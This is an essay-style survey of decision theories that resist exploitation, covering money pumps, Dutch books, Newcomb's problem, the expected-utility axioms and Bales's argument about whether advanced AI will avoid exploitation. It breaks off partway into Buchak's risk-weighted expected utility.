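# Decision theories designed to resist exploitation, and whether an agent can keep its values under them

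## What exploitation is and which values are at stake

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. One branch deals with exploitation, which means getting an agent to accept, by following its own decision rule, a result that is worse by its own values than another it could have had. Philosophers and economists have long defended particular decision rules by arguing that agents who break them can be exploited. More recent writers have designed new rules to prevent exploitation that the older ones allow. Each design raises the suspicion that the agent avoids exploitation by giving up some of its values or letting them guide it less.

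The simplest exploiter is a trader. *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) gives the example of Alex, who has a type C computer and $100. He prefers type A to type B, type B to type C, and type C to type A, and he would pay a dollar for any of these improvements. A dealer offers him a B for his C and a dollar, then an A for the B and a dollar, then a C for the A and a dollar. Alex accepts each offer and ends up with a type C computer and $97. His preferences allow the dealer to start again. A money pump is a series of trades like this one, each acceptable to the agent, that is certain to leave it worse off than if it had refused them all.

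Preferences can run in a circle even when each comparison is sensible taken alone. The same entry describes Jay, who must choose among a fascinating job with low pay, a fairly interesting job with decent pay, and a dull job with very good pay. He doesn't think a modest rise in salary is worth a step down in interest, so he prefers the first job to the second and the second to the third. But the third job pays so much more than the first that he prefers it to the first.

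One reply is that Alex should look ahead. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) agrees, and requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, because anyone can lose to a better-informed opponent without having reasoned badly. The ordinary pump fails when the agent has this knowledge. Suppose the agent starts with A, and the trader offers C for A, then B for C, and finally A for B at a small fee. Write A− for "A, less the fee", and suppose the fee is low enough that the agent prefers A− to B. The agent can see that if it holds B it will pay the fee, so accepting the second offer amounts to accepting A−. It prefers C to A−, so it takes C, refuses B, and pays nothing.

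A trader can also exploit the far-sighted agent by changing the order of the offers. In a version that Gustafsson developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, the trader asks for the fee first. If the agent pays, it keeps A and the dealing ends. If it refuses, the trader offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. The agent would accept the third offer, since it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C, and it prefers B to C, so it would accept B. Refusing to pay the fee would therefore leave it with B, and it prefers A− to B, so it pays. It knows exactly what is going on, yet it pays to keep something it could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

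This reasoning relies on separability, the requirement that a choice depend only on what can still happen. A diner halfway to a restaurant satisfies it if she compares the dinners she can still have and ignores the one she turned down at home. Without separability, the agent might refuse C at the third offer only because it had planned to refuse everything.

### Utilities, probabilities and plans

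A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Someone might give 10 to a dry week at the sea, 6 to a week at home and 2 to a wet week at the sea. Alex has no utility function over computers, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is the sum of p(o) × u(o) over all outcomes o, where p(o) is the probability of o under the option and u(o) is its utility. If the holidaymaker thinks dry weather is 75% likely, the trip has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, and she goes. If she thinks it is 25% likely, the trip's expected utility is 4, and she stays at home.

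An agent's probabilities can be inconsistent, much as Alex's preferences are. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.10 and gets back exactly $1, so it loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money whatever happens.

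An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking its observations into account. *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (Christensen 1996) gives an example. Before dinner, Christensen thinks the wine is 70% likely to be red, but 90% likely given that the main course is Italian sausages. The 70% is his prior for red wine. If he then learns only that there will be sausages, the standard rule for revising beliefs raises his probability to 90%.

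A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. "Open the red if sausages arrive, and the white if anything else does" is a policy for the same dinner. An agent can use its prior to judge policies before any dish arrives, and the policy that is best by the prior may include an act that looks bad once the dish is on the table. Updateless and functional decision theory, two of the newer designs, both have the agent consider more than the single act it faces, though in different ways.

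An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, it still wants to carry out the plan it earlier judged best. A worker who intends every January to save part of her June pay, but every June prefers to spend it, is not dynamically consistent. Binding means fixing a later act in advance, so that the agent has no choice to make when the time comes. Odysseus bound himself by having his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, so that he could hear the Sirens and live. A milder remedy for the worker is a payroll scheme that saves the money automatically and charges a penalty for withdrawals. Strictly speaking, this is an incentive rather than binding, because she can still choose to spend the money in June, though the penalty makes that option worse.

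### Newcomb's problem

The definition of expected utility doesn't specify which probabilities to use when the agent's act is correlated with the state of the world. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act whose performance would be the best news about the world. The two rules usually agree. For example, studying for an exam makes passing more likely, and it is also good news about whether one will pass.

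They differ in a case that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it as follows. An agent sees an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

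| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and let a dollar count as one unit of utility. An EDT agent weights each payoff by the probability of the forecast given the act. The expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the expected value of two-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box, and would do the same if the predictor were right only 51% of the time.

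An agent that follows CDT reasons that its choice cannot change a forecast already made. Let p be the probability it assigns to the million being in the box. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of p, so the agent takes both boxes.

*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, on the explanatory site Arbital, gives a simple argument for each side of Newcomb's problem. People who take one box tend to leave rich, yet the opaque box is already full or empty before anyone chooses. Many causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers end up with more money, but reply that the set-up rewards irrational people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they can even allow that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast, while denying that one-boxing itself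 is rational.

### Four exploiters

The trader relies on the agent's inconsistent preferences. It only needs to know the circle of preferences and make its offers in the right order, without risking its own money or having private knowledge of the world. Similarly, the bookmaker who sells the two rain tickets relies on the agent's inconsistent probabilities.

A predictor relies on foreseeable choices, so even an agent with fully coherent preferences can be vulnerable to it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes both boxes has a utility function and coherent probabilities, but still gets only $1,000. Whether this is exploitation depends on what the agent "could have had". An evidential decision theorist will say it could have had $1 million by taking one box. A causal decision theorist will say the opaque box was already empty, so the agent could not have had more than $1,000. Much of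 the dispute over predictors is about which comparison matters.

A threat is a conditional promise to harm the target, made to change its behaviour, that the threatener would prefer not to carry out. It relies on the target's willingness to give in. Derek Parfit, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, imagined a robber who orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot the man's children if he refuses. The man thinks the robber will probably kill them all anyway, to leave no witnesses, so he swallows a drug that makes him briefly irrational and invites the robber to go ahead. No threat can now get the safe open, and the robber's best course is to leave before the police arrive. The man's preferences had been consistent all along. He was a useful target because he would respond to a threat against his children as any sane father would.

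The promiser relies on the agent's concern for huge stakes, even at tiny probabilities. A stranger asks for $10 and promises a benefit that the agent values at 10¹⁵ dollars. The agent gives the promise only a one in 10¹² chance of being kept, but the expected value of paying is $1,000, so it pays. If it hesitates, the stranger can promise a larger benefit, and the trick will keep working unless the agent's probability falls as fast as the promise grows. The agent's preferences aren't circular, and nobody is threatening it. By its own calculations it is doing well, even if it pays every day and almost certainly gets nothing back, so it is less clear than in Alex's case that the result is worse by the agent's own values.

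### What an agent might keep

If an agent adopts a decision rule that defeats one of these exploiters, we can ask whether it has kept its ordinary values. These are the concerns it had beforehand, such as its own welfare, caution about risk, and attachment to goods that it cannot rank against each other. The question has four possible meanings, and the answer for the same agent can depend on which one we mean.

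One test of whether an agent has kept its values is whether it still ranks outcomes as it did. Alex can escape the dealer by ceasing to prefer C to A, but then he has changed what he wants. Gustafsson argues that this does not defend the old preferences, because if Alex has to drop them to be safe, the money-pump argument has succeeded. An agent can also escape by redescribing the outcomes. It might prefer A− to B in general but prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A for nothing", which would let it refuse the fee at the start. Gustafsson objects that if descriptions can be as fine as one likes, no sequence of choices will ever count as irrational. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Whether an agent has kept its ranking therefore depends partly on what counts as an outcome, which is disputed.

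An agent's attitude to risk is separate from its ranking of sure outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser can be cautious with money, because a second million may add less utility than the first, but it cannot be cautious about utility. It must be indifferent between a sure 50 units of utility and a coin toss for 100 or nothing, since both average 50. Many people would take the sure 50 even after being told that the units already allow for the declining value of money. An agent that adopts a rule forbidding this preference can keep its whole ranking of sure outcomes and still lose something it cared about. Some money-pump arguments target this kind of caution, and others target agents that cannot rank all their options.

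Special concern for oneself is also at stake. Suppose two patients are alike in every respect and there is only one dose of medicine. They can agree on every fact about the world, and on how good each outcome is for each patient, and still want different things, because each wants the dose for themselves. Such values, which refer to the agent's own position, are called indexical. They are harder to keep when an agent chooses as if on behalf of everyone who reasons as it does.

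Finally, an agent may care about what actually happens and give no weight to what might have happened. Imagine an insurer that collects its premium at the end of the year, cannot enforce payment, and covers only customers whom it correctly expects to pay whether or not there has been a fire. In January, paying is the best policy available. By December, there has been no fire. Paying now gains the customer nothing in the year that actually took place, because the policy of paying would have helped only if there had been a fire. A customer who cares only about the actual year will want to keep the money, while one who sticks to the January policy will pay. The two may still rank outcomes the same way, have the same attitude to risk and be equally selfish.

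### Exploitable in principle and exploited in fact

The Dutch book theorem shows that if an agent's betting odds violate the laws of probability, some set of bets at those odds is certain to lose, but not that anyone will offer those bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the agent may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may simply refuse to bet. The agent could even profit, since the same bets with the sides reversed give it a sure gain.

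Most defenders of these arguments treat exploitability as a sign of irrationality rather than a practical danger. Christensen grants that vulnerability to a Dutch book is no real practical liability, but he takes it as a symptom of flawed beliefs. On his view, an agent's degrees of belief sanction certain odds as fair, other things being equal. If reasoning alone can show how to turn those odds into a certain loss, something is wrong with the odds, and so with the beliefs that sanctioned them. Gustafsson takes a similar view of money pumps. A loss of one cent would serve his argument as well as a loss of a million dollars, because the argument is about the structure of the preferences. Rabinowicz (2000), however, questions in *Money Pump with Foresight* whether exploitability has to be a proof of irrationality.

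Whether an exploitable agent is actually exploited also depends on the exploiter. Alex can keep his circular preferences without losing money as long as he avoids dealers. Newcomb's two-boxer loses nothing in a world without predictors. With threats, however, being exploitable can bring about the exploitation, because a threatener has reason to target only agents who will give in. An agent that expects to meet threateners therefore has a practical reason to care how it would respond, even if it sees nothing irrational in giving in.

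## The case that only expected-utility maximisers are safe from money pumps

Circular preferences are only one departure from expected utility. A person without them may still be unable to rank two careers, or may pay extra for certainty, and neither looks foolish. Defenders of expected utility argue that a trader can exploit these departures as well. If they are right, an agent that wants to be safe from every money pump must maximise expected utility, and everything it cares about has to fit into a utility function.

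The argument starts from a mathematical result. An agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if its preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then it prefers a lottery that gives X with some probability and otherwise Z to a lottery that gives Y with that same probability and otherwise Z.
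- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

The proof doesn't involve trade, so for each axiom Gustafsson tries to construct a series of offers in which any agent that violates the axiom pays for something it could have kept for free. He thinks he has done this for completeness, transitivity and independence, and nearly done it for continuity.

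For transitivity, he has to deal with preferences that fall short of a full circle. Suppose a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell three from one and prefers three. Small prices turn her preferences into a circle. She prefers three lumps for two cents to one lump for free, because the extra sweetness is worth that much to her. But she prefers one lump for free to two lumps for one cent, and two lumps for one cent to three lumps for two cents, because in each case the cups taste the same to her and the first is cheaper. A trader can then deal with her as he would with Alex.

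### Goods the agent cannot rank

Completeness is harder to defend. Suppose a doctor could work in a village practice or in a research laboratory. She prefers neither post, but she isn't indifferent between them. If she were, an extra $500 from the village would make her prefer that post, and it doesn't. Let A be the village post, A+ the same post with the $500, and B the laboratory post. She prefers A+ to A and cannot compare B with either.

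She holds A+, and a recruiter offers her B in exchange. She does not prefer A+ to B, so she may accept. He then offers her A for B, and she may accept that too, which would leave her back in the village without the $500.

This pump is unforced because the doctor's preferences permit every trade but require none, so she can keep A+ or stop at the laboratory. In a forced pump, the agent's preferences require it to go along at every step, just as far-sighted Alex has to pay the fee at the start. Gustafsson points out that an unforced pump is also a poor scheme for the recruiter, because the doctor may stop halfway, and then he has only exchanged one post for another.

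To build a forced version, Gustafsson argues for a rule of precaution. The doctor should keep A+ if giving it up would lead to a choice between A and something she doesn't prefer to A. He reasons that a doctor who gives up A+ and ends with A has made a mistake. Her last trade was only a choice between two posts she couldn't rank, so the mistake was giving up A+. Whether that was a mistake can't depend on what she does afterwards, so she should keep A+ even if she would have stopped at the laboratory.

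The rule protects her from the two-step scheme but exposes her to a longer one. Suppose she now holds the plain village post. The recruiter makes her up to four offers, in this order, stopping when she accepts one: pay $1 and keep the village post, pay $2 and keep it, take the laboratory, or take the laboratory and pay $1. If she refuses all four, she keeps the village post and pays nothing.

She works backwards from the last offer, where she would be choosing between the village post and the laboratory less $1. She cannot rank these, so she might take either. If she refused the free move to the laboratory, she might therefore end up with the laboratory less $1, and could not get anything she prefers to the laboratory, so by the rule of precaution she would accept the move. This means that when the recruiter asks for $2, she would be choosing between the village post less $2 and the laboratory.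 She cannot rank those either, so she might pay. Refusing to pay $1 at the start could thus cost her $2, and could not get her anything she prefers to the village post less $1, so she pays the dollar.

The obvious objection is that the doctor controls her later choices. If she knows she will not throw money away, it is odd for her to pay for protection against herself. Gustafsson considers an agent who is certain that it will break such deadlocks by a fixed rule. He replies that if only the remaining options matter, the rule cannot make it irrational to choose the other way. The pump therefore depends on this assumption, which is called separability. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, stresses that money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions, unlike the theorem about the four axioms. He thinks one of the assumptions behind the completeness pump is probably false.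 This pump is the easiest to resist of those Gustafsson counts as complete.

To be safe from the money pump, the doctor would have to give up her attachment to goods she cannot rank. Gustafsson makes this demand as weak as he can by treating a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can produce a sum it has never stored. She therefore doesn't have to compare the two posts, but if she does, she must find one at least as good as the other.

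When a small bonus added to one option doesn't settle a choice, some would say the person hasn't finished judging the options, while others would defend the response. Jean-Paul Sartre described a man torn between caring for his mother and fighting for his country. If a small sum settled the matter for him, we might think he had missed what was at stake. Philosophers usually cite this insensitivity to small bonuses as evidence that preferences can be incomplete. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) examines when it reveals incompleteness and concludes that it need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

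### Paying for certainty

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets and four lotteries on it.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 makes them millionaires for certain. They also prefer L4 to L3, because they will probably win nothing either way, and a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million.

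No utility function fits both preferences. Tickets 12–100 add the same expected utility to L1 as to L2, so preferring L1 to L2 requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0). Those tickets also add the same amount to L3 as to L4, so preferring L4 to L3 requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be less than that sum.

The simplest pump starts with an agent who holds L3 and pays a fee to exchange it for L4. Someone then draws a ticket and announces only whether its number is 11 or lower. If so, the agent now has a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, and it pays a second fee to exchange this for a sure $1 million. The agent ends up with what L3 would have given it, $1 million on tickets 1–11 and nothing on the rest, minus one or two fees.

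This pump works only on someone who also prefers the sure million to a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Gustafsson notes that Allais's two preferences do not commit anyone to this third one, though someone who likes certainty may well have it. The pump also fails if the agent expects to swap back, because it will then see that the first fee buys nothing.

As with Alex, the trader can ask for his fee first. Suppose the agent holds L4 and has the extra preference. The trader asks for $1 to go away. If the agent refuses, he will wait for the draw and, if the ticket is 11 or lower, offer a sure $1 million in exchange for the gamble. The agent knows it would accept that offer, so refusing the fee amounts to holding L3. It prefers L4 less $1 to L3, so it pays, even though it could have kept L4 without paying by refusing both the fee and the exchange.

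Gustafsson also has a pump that needs only Allais's two preferences. Suppose the agent is to receive L3 if a coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. A trader offers to go away for $1. If the agent refuses, he will toss the coin and then, for a fee of $2, offer L4 in place of L3 or L1 in place of L2. The agent would accept either exchange, so if it refuses to pay $1, it will pay $2 for a gamble that gives L4 on heads and L1 on tails. Overall, that gamble offers a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The agent's original gamble offers the same chances, so the agent pays $1 to avoid paying $2 for what it already has. Even the most cautious agent should find that $1 payment acceptable, since no attitude to risk favours the same chances at a higher price.

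To escape the pump, the agent has to give up a special concern for certainty, though it can keep ordinary caution about money. It has to stop letting tickets 12–100 affect a choice between two lotteries that pay the same on those tickets. Going home with nothing when a million was certain is different from losing a long shot, and people who choose L1 often have this in mind. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such preferences, so at least some people keep them on reflection, even though they sound like a mistake when described in terms of tickets.

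An agent can keep some concerns that seem to conflict with independence. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child directly. Gustafsson says that she cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes, and the mother breaks no axiom. The same reasoning would make Allais's preferences consistent with independence if a rational person could care, for its own sake, about the disappointment of losing a sure million.

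The money pump with the coin also works against people who are wary of unknown odds, a wariness many would call prudent. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow, choosing the bet with known odds each time. Yellow pays the same in both bets of each pair, so these preferences break independence, as the ones in Allais's example do.

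### Impatience that changes with the calendar

A third kind of agent can lose money without breaking any of the four axioms. Suppose it values a sum at its amount divided by (1 + 0.2 × days of delay). It values $100 now at 100 and $150 in 7 days at 150 ÷ 2.4 = 62.5, so it takes the $100. But it values $100 in 30 days at 100 ÷ 7 ≈ 14.3 and $150 in 37 days at 150 ÷ 8.4 ≈ 17.9, so it would rather wait for the $150. This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first days of delay and slowly after that.

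Suppose an agent has a claim to $100 on day 30. Today it pays $1 to exchange that claim for $150 on day 37. Its preference for the larger payment weakens as the dates approach, and by day 21 it values the two claims equally. On day 30 it pays another $1 to swap back and receive the $100 immediately, so it has spent $2 to get the payment it would have received anyway.

An agent that foresees this will not pay the first dollar, but the trader can again reverse the order. He lets the agent start with the claim to $150 and announces that on day 30 he will offer $100 in cash for it, unless the agent pays him $1 today to stay away. The agent expects to give in on day 30, and today it would rather have the $150, so it pays. Like the worker with her payroll scheme, it has bought a kind of binding, though it could have kept the claim without paying by refusing the cash.

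At every moment this agent can have complete, transitive, independent and continuous preferences, and maximise expected utility by the values just given, but its utility function changes from one day to the next. The claim that expected-utility maximisers are safe therefore holds only if their preferences stay fixed, as Gustafsson stipulates in his cases. He argues that under this condition a maximiser with foresight avoids exploitation even in an infinite series of trades.

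Gustafsson's reply to the philosopher Brian Hedden depends on the same condition. Hedden compares a pumped agent to the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each choose rationally but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Gustafsson answers that the two players want different things, while the agent wants the same things at every step and so should be able to coordinate with itself. That answer doesn't apply to the hyperbolic discounter, who wants different things on day 0 and day 30.

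This agent has to give up less than the doctor does to be safe. It only has to stop giving extra weight to rewards that are about to arrive, and it can still care more about the near future than the far future if it discounts at a steady rate. If each day of delay multiplies value by 0.95, $150 is worth an extra week's wait, whether the week starts now or in a month. If the factor is 0.9, it isn't worth the wait in either case. The extra weight on imminent rewards is the easiest of the three concerns to call a mistake, since the agent itself will pay in advance to stop it. Still, the urgency on day 30 may reflect something real, such as rent that has fallen due, and the earlier self has no obvious authority to overrule it.

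### Hammond's argument without a trader

The economist Peter Hammond derives expected-utility maximisation without appealing to fees or traders. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), he represents decisions as trees, diagrams that branch wherever the agent chooses, a chance event occurs or an unknown state of the world matters. He sets two main requirements. In any part of a tree, the agent must act as it would if that part were the whole problem. Its behaviour must also depend only on the available consequences, so two trees that offer the same range of consequences must lead to the same results, even if their choices are arranged differently.

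The doctor breaks the second requirement. If she chooses among A+, A and B all at once, she would never take A, because she could take A+. But if she first chooses whether to keep A+ or give it up, and then chooses between A and B, she may end up with A. The two trees contain the same posts and differ only in the order of the choices.

An agent with Allais's preferences who also prefers the sure million to the 10 in 11 chance of $5 million ends up with a different prospect depending on when it decides, even though the same prospects are open to it. If it must decide before the draw what to do if one of tickets 1–11 is drawn, it chooses the gamble, since it prefers L4 to L3. If it decides after learning that the number is 11 or lower, it takes the million.

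Hammond shows that his requirements imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. In a later paper, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), he proves that an agent's rankings of pairs of options are what he calls prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive, satisfy independence, and obey a strict version of the sure-thing principle. Roughly, that principle means that if two options differ only when a certain event occurs, an agent that prefers one of them given that event must prefer it overall.

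Hammond's argument shows that anyone who keeps incomplete preferences, or Allais's, must let the arrangement of choices and chances affect where they end up, a drawback that the fees can obscure. Defenders of those preferences may accept this and reply that what someone risked or turned down on the way is part of what matters. Hammond's second requirement is then the point in dispute.

### The gap at continuity

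Hammond assumes continuity instead of deriving it. Gustafsson tries to support it with a trade, but the trade does not guarantee a loss. His example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any chance of death, however small, for the second bar. Such a person would pay a fixed amount, say a penny, to remove a 10% risk of death, and the same amount to remove a risk of one in a billion. A trader can therefore collect a fixed sum for removing an arbitrarily small risk. Gustafsson finds this almost as damning as a money pump, though he allows that it is less damning if the agent cares infinitely more about one outcome than another.

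He also mentions a decision rule that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity. The rule compares prospects by their chances of the worst outcome and considers the next worst only to break a tie. An agent that follows it is very timid and does not maximise expected utility, yet cannot be pumped to a sure loss. The claim that only expected-utility maximisers are safe from money pumps is therefore false if taken literally. Gustafsson can still claim that safe agents satisfy the other three axioms, and that those who reject continuity look unreasonable for a related reason.

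The ordinary value at stake is a refusal to risk some things for a lesser gain, however small the risk. Many people say they hold this value about human life, but few act on it, since they will accept a tiny risk of being killed when they cross a road to buy a candy bar.

### What the pumps assume

The crudest money pumps assume that the agent considers trades one at a time, as if each were the last. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls this a serious flaw and treats the trades as a single sequential problem. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects similarly to the standard pump. Gustafsson shows that the standard pump can still exploit an agent that looks over all its plans and starts on a good one, if the agent ignores the possibility that it will later abandon the plan.

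His improved pumps rely instead on backward induction, which means predicting one's last choice and reasoning back to the first. This method has a well-known difficulty. If Alex refuses the opening fee that his preferences require him to pay, he has acted irrationally, and it is unclear why he should expect to choose rationally at the next offer. Without that expectation, he no longer has his reason to pay the fee.

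Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed their pump to get round this. The offers stop as soon as the agent does what backward induction recommends, so they need to assume only that the agent remains rational, and trusts itself to remain so, as long as it has made no mistake. Suppose Alex could reach the last of the three offers, C for A, without a mistake. He would accept it, which makes it a mistake to refuse the previous offer, B for A. But he must refuse that offer to reach the last one, so the supposition is false. Now suppose he could reach the offer of B without a mistake. He would accept it, which makes it a mistake to refuse the fee. This is another contradiction, so he has to pay the fee.

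Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole set-up, which makes the pumps better tests of rationality but less likely to happen, because few swindlers reveal their whole scheme. The pumps also require that an agent who prefers X to Y would accept some loss, perhaps a tiny one, to have X instead of Y. Otherwise the agent could avoid being exploited by never paying for anything.

The argument depends most on separability. The doctor may not refuse the recruiter's last offer on the ground that she once turned down something better, and the holder of L4 may not refuse the million at the draw on the ground that it had planned to keep the gamble. Gustafsson regards whatever the agent gave up earlier as a sunk cost. An agent that holds to its earlier plan can turn down these trades, and much of the resistance to his conclusion starts from this point. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *On The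 Independence Axiom*, singles out independence as the axiom that is enormously important to the theory's structure and also the most open to question. Its sequel, *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, grants that independence supports expected utility as part of a larger set of assumptions, but denies that rejecting it is inconsistent in itself.

### From avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility

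Gustafsson asks whether exploitable preferences are rational. Whether capable agents will actually avoid having them is a separate question, discussed mainly in connection with AI. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, inspired an argument that sufficiently sophisticated systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers, because anything else would leave them open to exploitation. The philosopher Adam Bales discusses this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) and applies it to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least roughly as capable as humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

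Bales reconstructs the argument from two premises and adds a third, but he rejects all three. The first two are that an exploitability argument supports each of the four axioms and that such systems will not be exploitable. If both hold, the systems will satisfy the axioms and so act as if they maximised expected utility. The third, which the conclusion needs to be useful, is that knowing this would help us predict what the systems do.

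Problems with continuity are enough to defeat the claim about the axioms. Bales doubts that systems will avoid Gustafsson's near-pump as they might avoid a real money pump. A system that gave infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people would pay a fixed cost to reduce the chance of that suffering, however small the reduction, but this need not make the system easy to exploit. If a stranger promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether the £100 could do more for its goal elsewhere, especially as the stranger might be lying. Bales thinks a defender of the claim could drop continuity and use a weaker formal model, or keep continuity as an explicit simplifying assumption.

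Bales's objections to the second premise concern whether removing exploitability is worth the effort. The case for the premise is that developers and AI systems themselves will work hard to make AI competent, market selection will favour competence, and exploitability gets in the way of it. Bales answers that organisations under heavy competitive pressure remain exploitable. A company board that votes by majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if every member has consistent preferences, and companies still use majority votes. He admits that this is suggestive at best, since a board is a group and may have other reasons to vote.

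Bales also thinks that immunity to money pumps protects an agent from very little. It helps only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the goods to trade. Someone who wants to take advantage of the agent can also use fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, all of which work on expected-utility maximisers too. He leaves open whether AI systems would face greater danger from each other, for instance if an adversary could read a system's source code.

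Making a system immune to money pumps also takes effort that could go into making it better at something else, such as finance. Choosing exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would is computationally intractable for an agent that describes the world in fine enough detail, though the agent may be able to approximate those choices.

An agent with cyclic preferences may also have to give up some of what it values to become safe from money pumps. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and helps to train a successor without this cycle. The successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will spend resources to get A instead of C, making things worse by the original system's preferences, which rank C above A. If the original cares about outcomes no matter which agent brings them about, it has a reason to leave the cycle in place. The same reasoning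 applies to anyone who considers changing their own cyclic preferences, so an agent could fully understand a money pump and still keep the preferences that expose it to one.

Bales accepts a weaker version of the premise, that exploitability will push AI systems towards approximating expected-utility maximisers, most strongly in situations that they are likely to meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. None of this affects Gustafsson's claim that exploitable preferences are irrational.

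The third premise fails because any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. It looks like Alex, but it may value a banana above an apple at the first trade, a carrot above a banana at the second, and an apple above a carrot at the third. Gustafsson can dismiss such descriptions by restricting which differences a rational agent may care about. Someone trying to predict a machine's behaviour cannot, so they need evidence about which utility functions real systems are likely to have. Bales suggests studying current training methods, or presuming that the functions will be fairly simple. He adds that once we know that much about a system's goals, we may learn more about its behaviour from them than from the mathematics of expected utility.

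## The case for keeping unusual preferences and planning ahead

Gustafsson's money pumps work only on an agent that ignores what it planned or turned down earlier. Philosophers who want to keep unusual preferences usually reject that condition. They think the recruiter profits from the doctor's bad planning, and that she could protect herself from him without changing her preferences.

An agent can act over time in three ways. A naive chooser starts on the plan it now likes best and ignores the chance that it will change its mind. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and picks the best plan among those it will carry out. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and carries it out, even if it later prefers to do something else.

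In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen introduced resolute choice and defended it as rational. He argued that the usual axioms follow from plausible conditions on choice over time, but that these conditions can conflict, and that weakening them to avoid the conflict undermines the axioms. He traced the contrast between naive and sophisticated choice to the economist Robert Strotz, who mostly had in mind people who overvalue the near future. The contrast applies just as well to Allais's lotteries.

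### Allais's preferences in two stages

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak defends Allais's preferences and offers a rule that allows them, risk-weighted expected utility. List the utilities of a prospect from worst to best as u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Its value is then

u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The function r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* discusses an agent called Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². Rhoda values a coin toss that yields 100 units of utility or nothing at 0.5² × 100 = 25, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would value it at 50.

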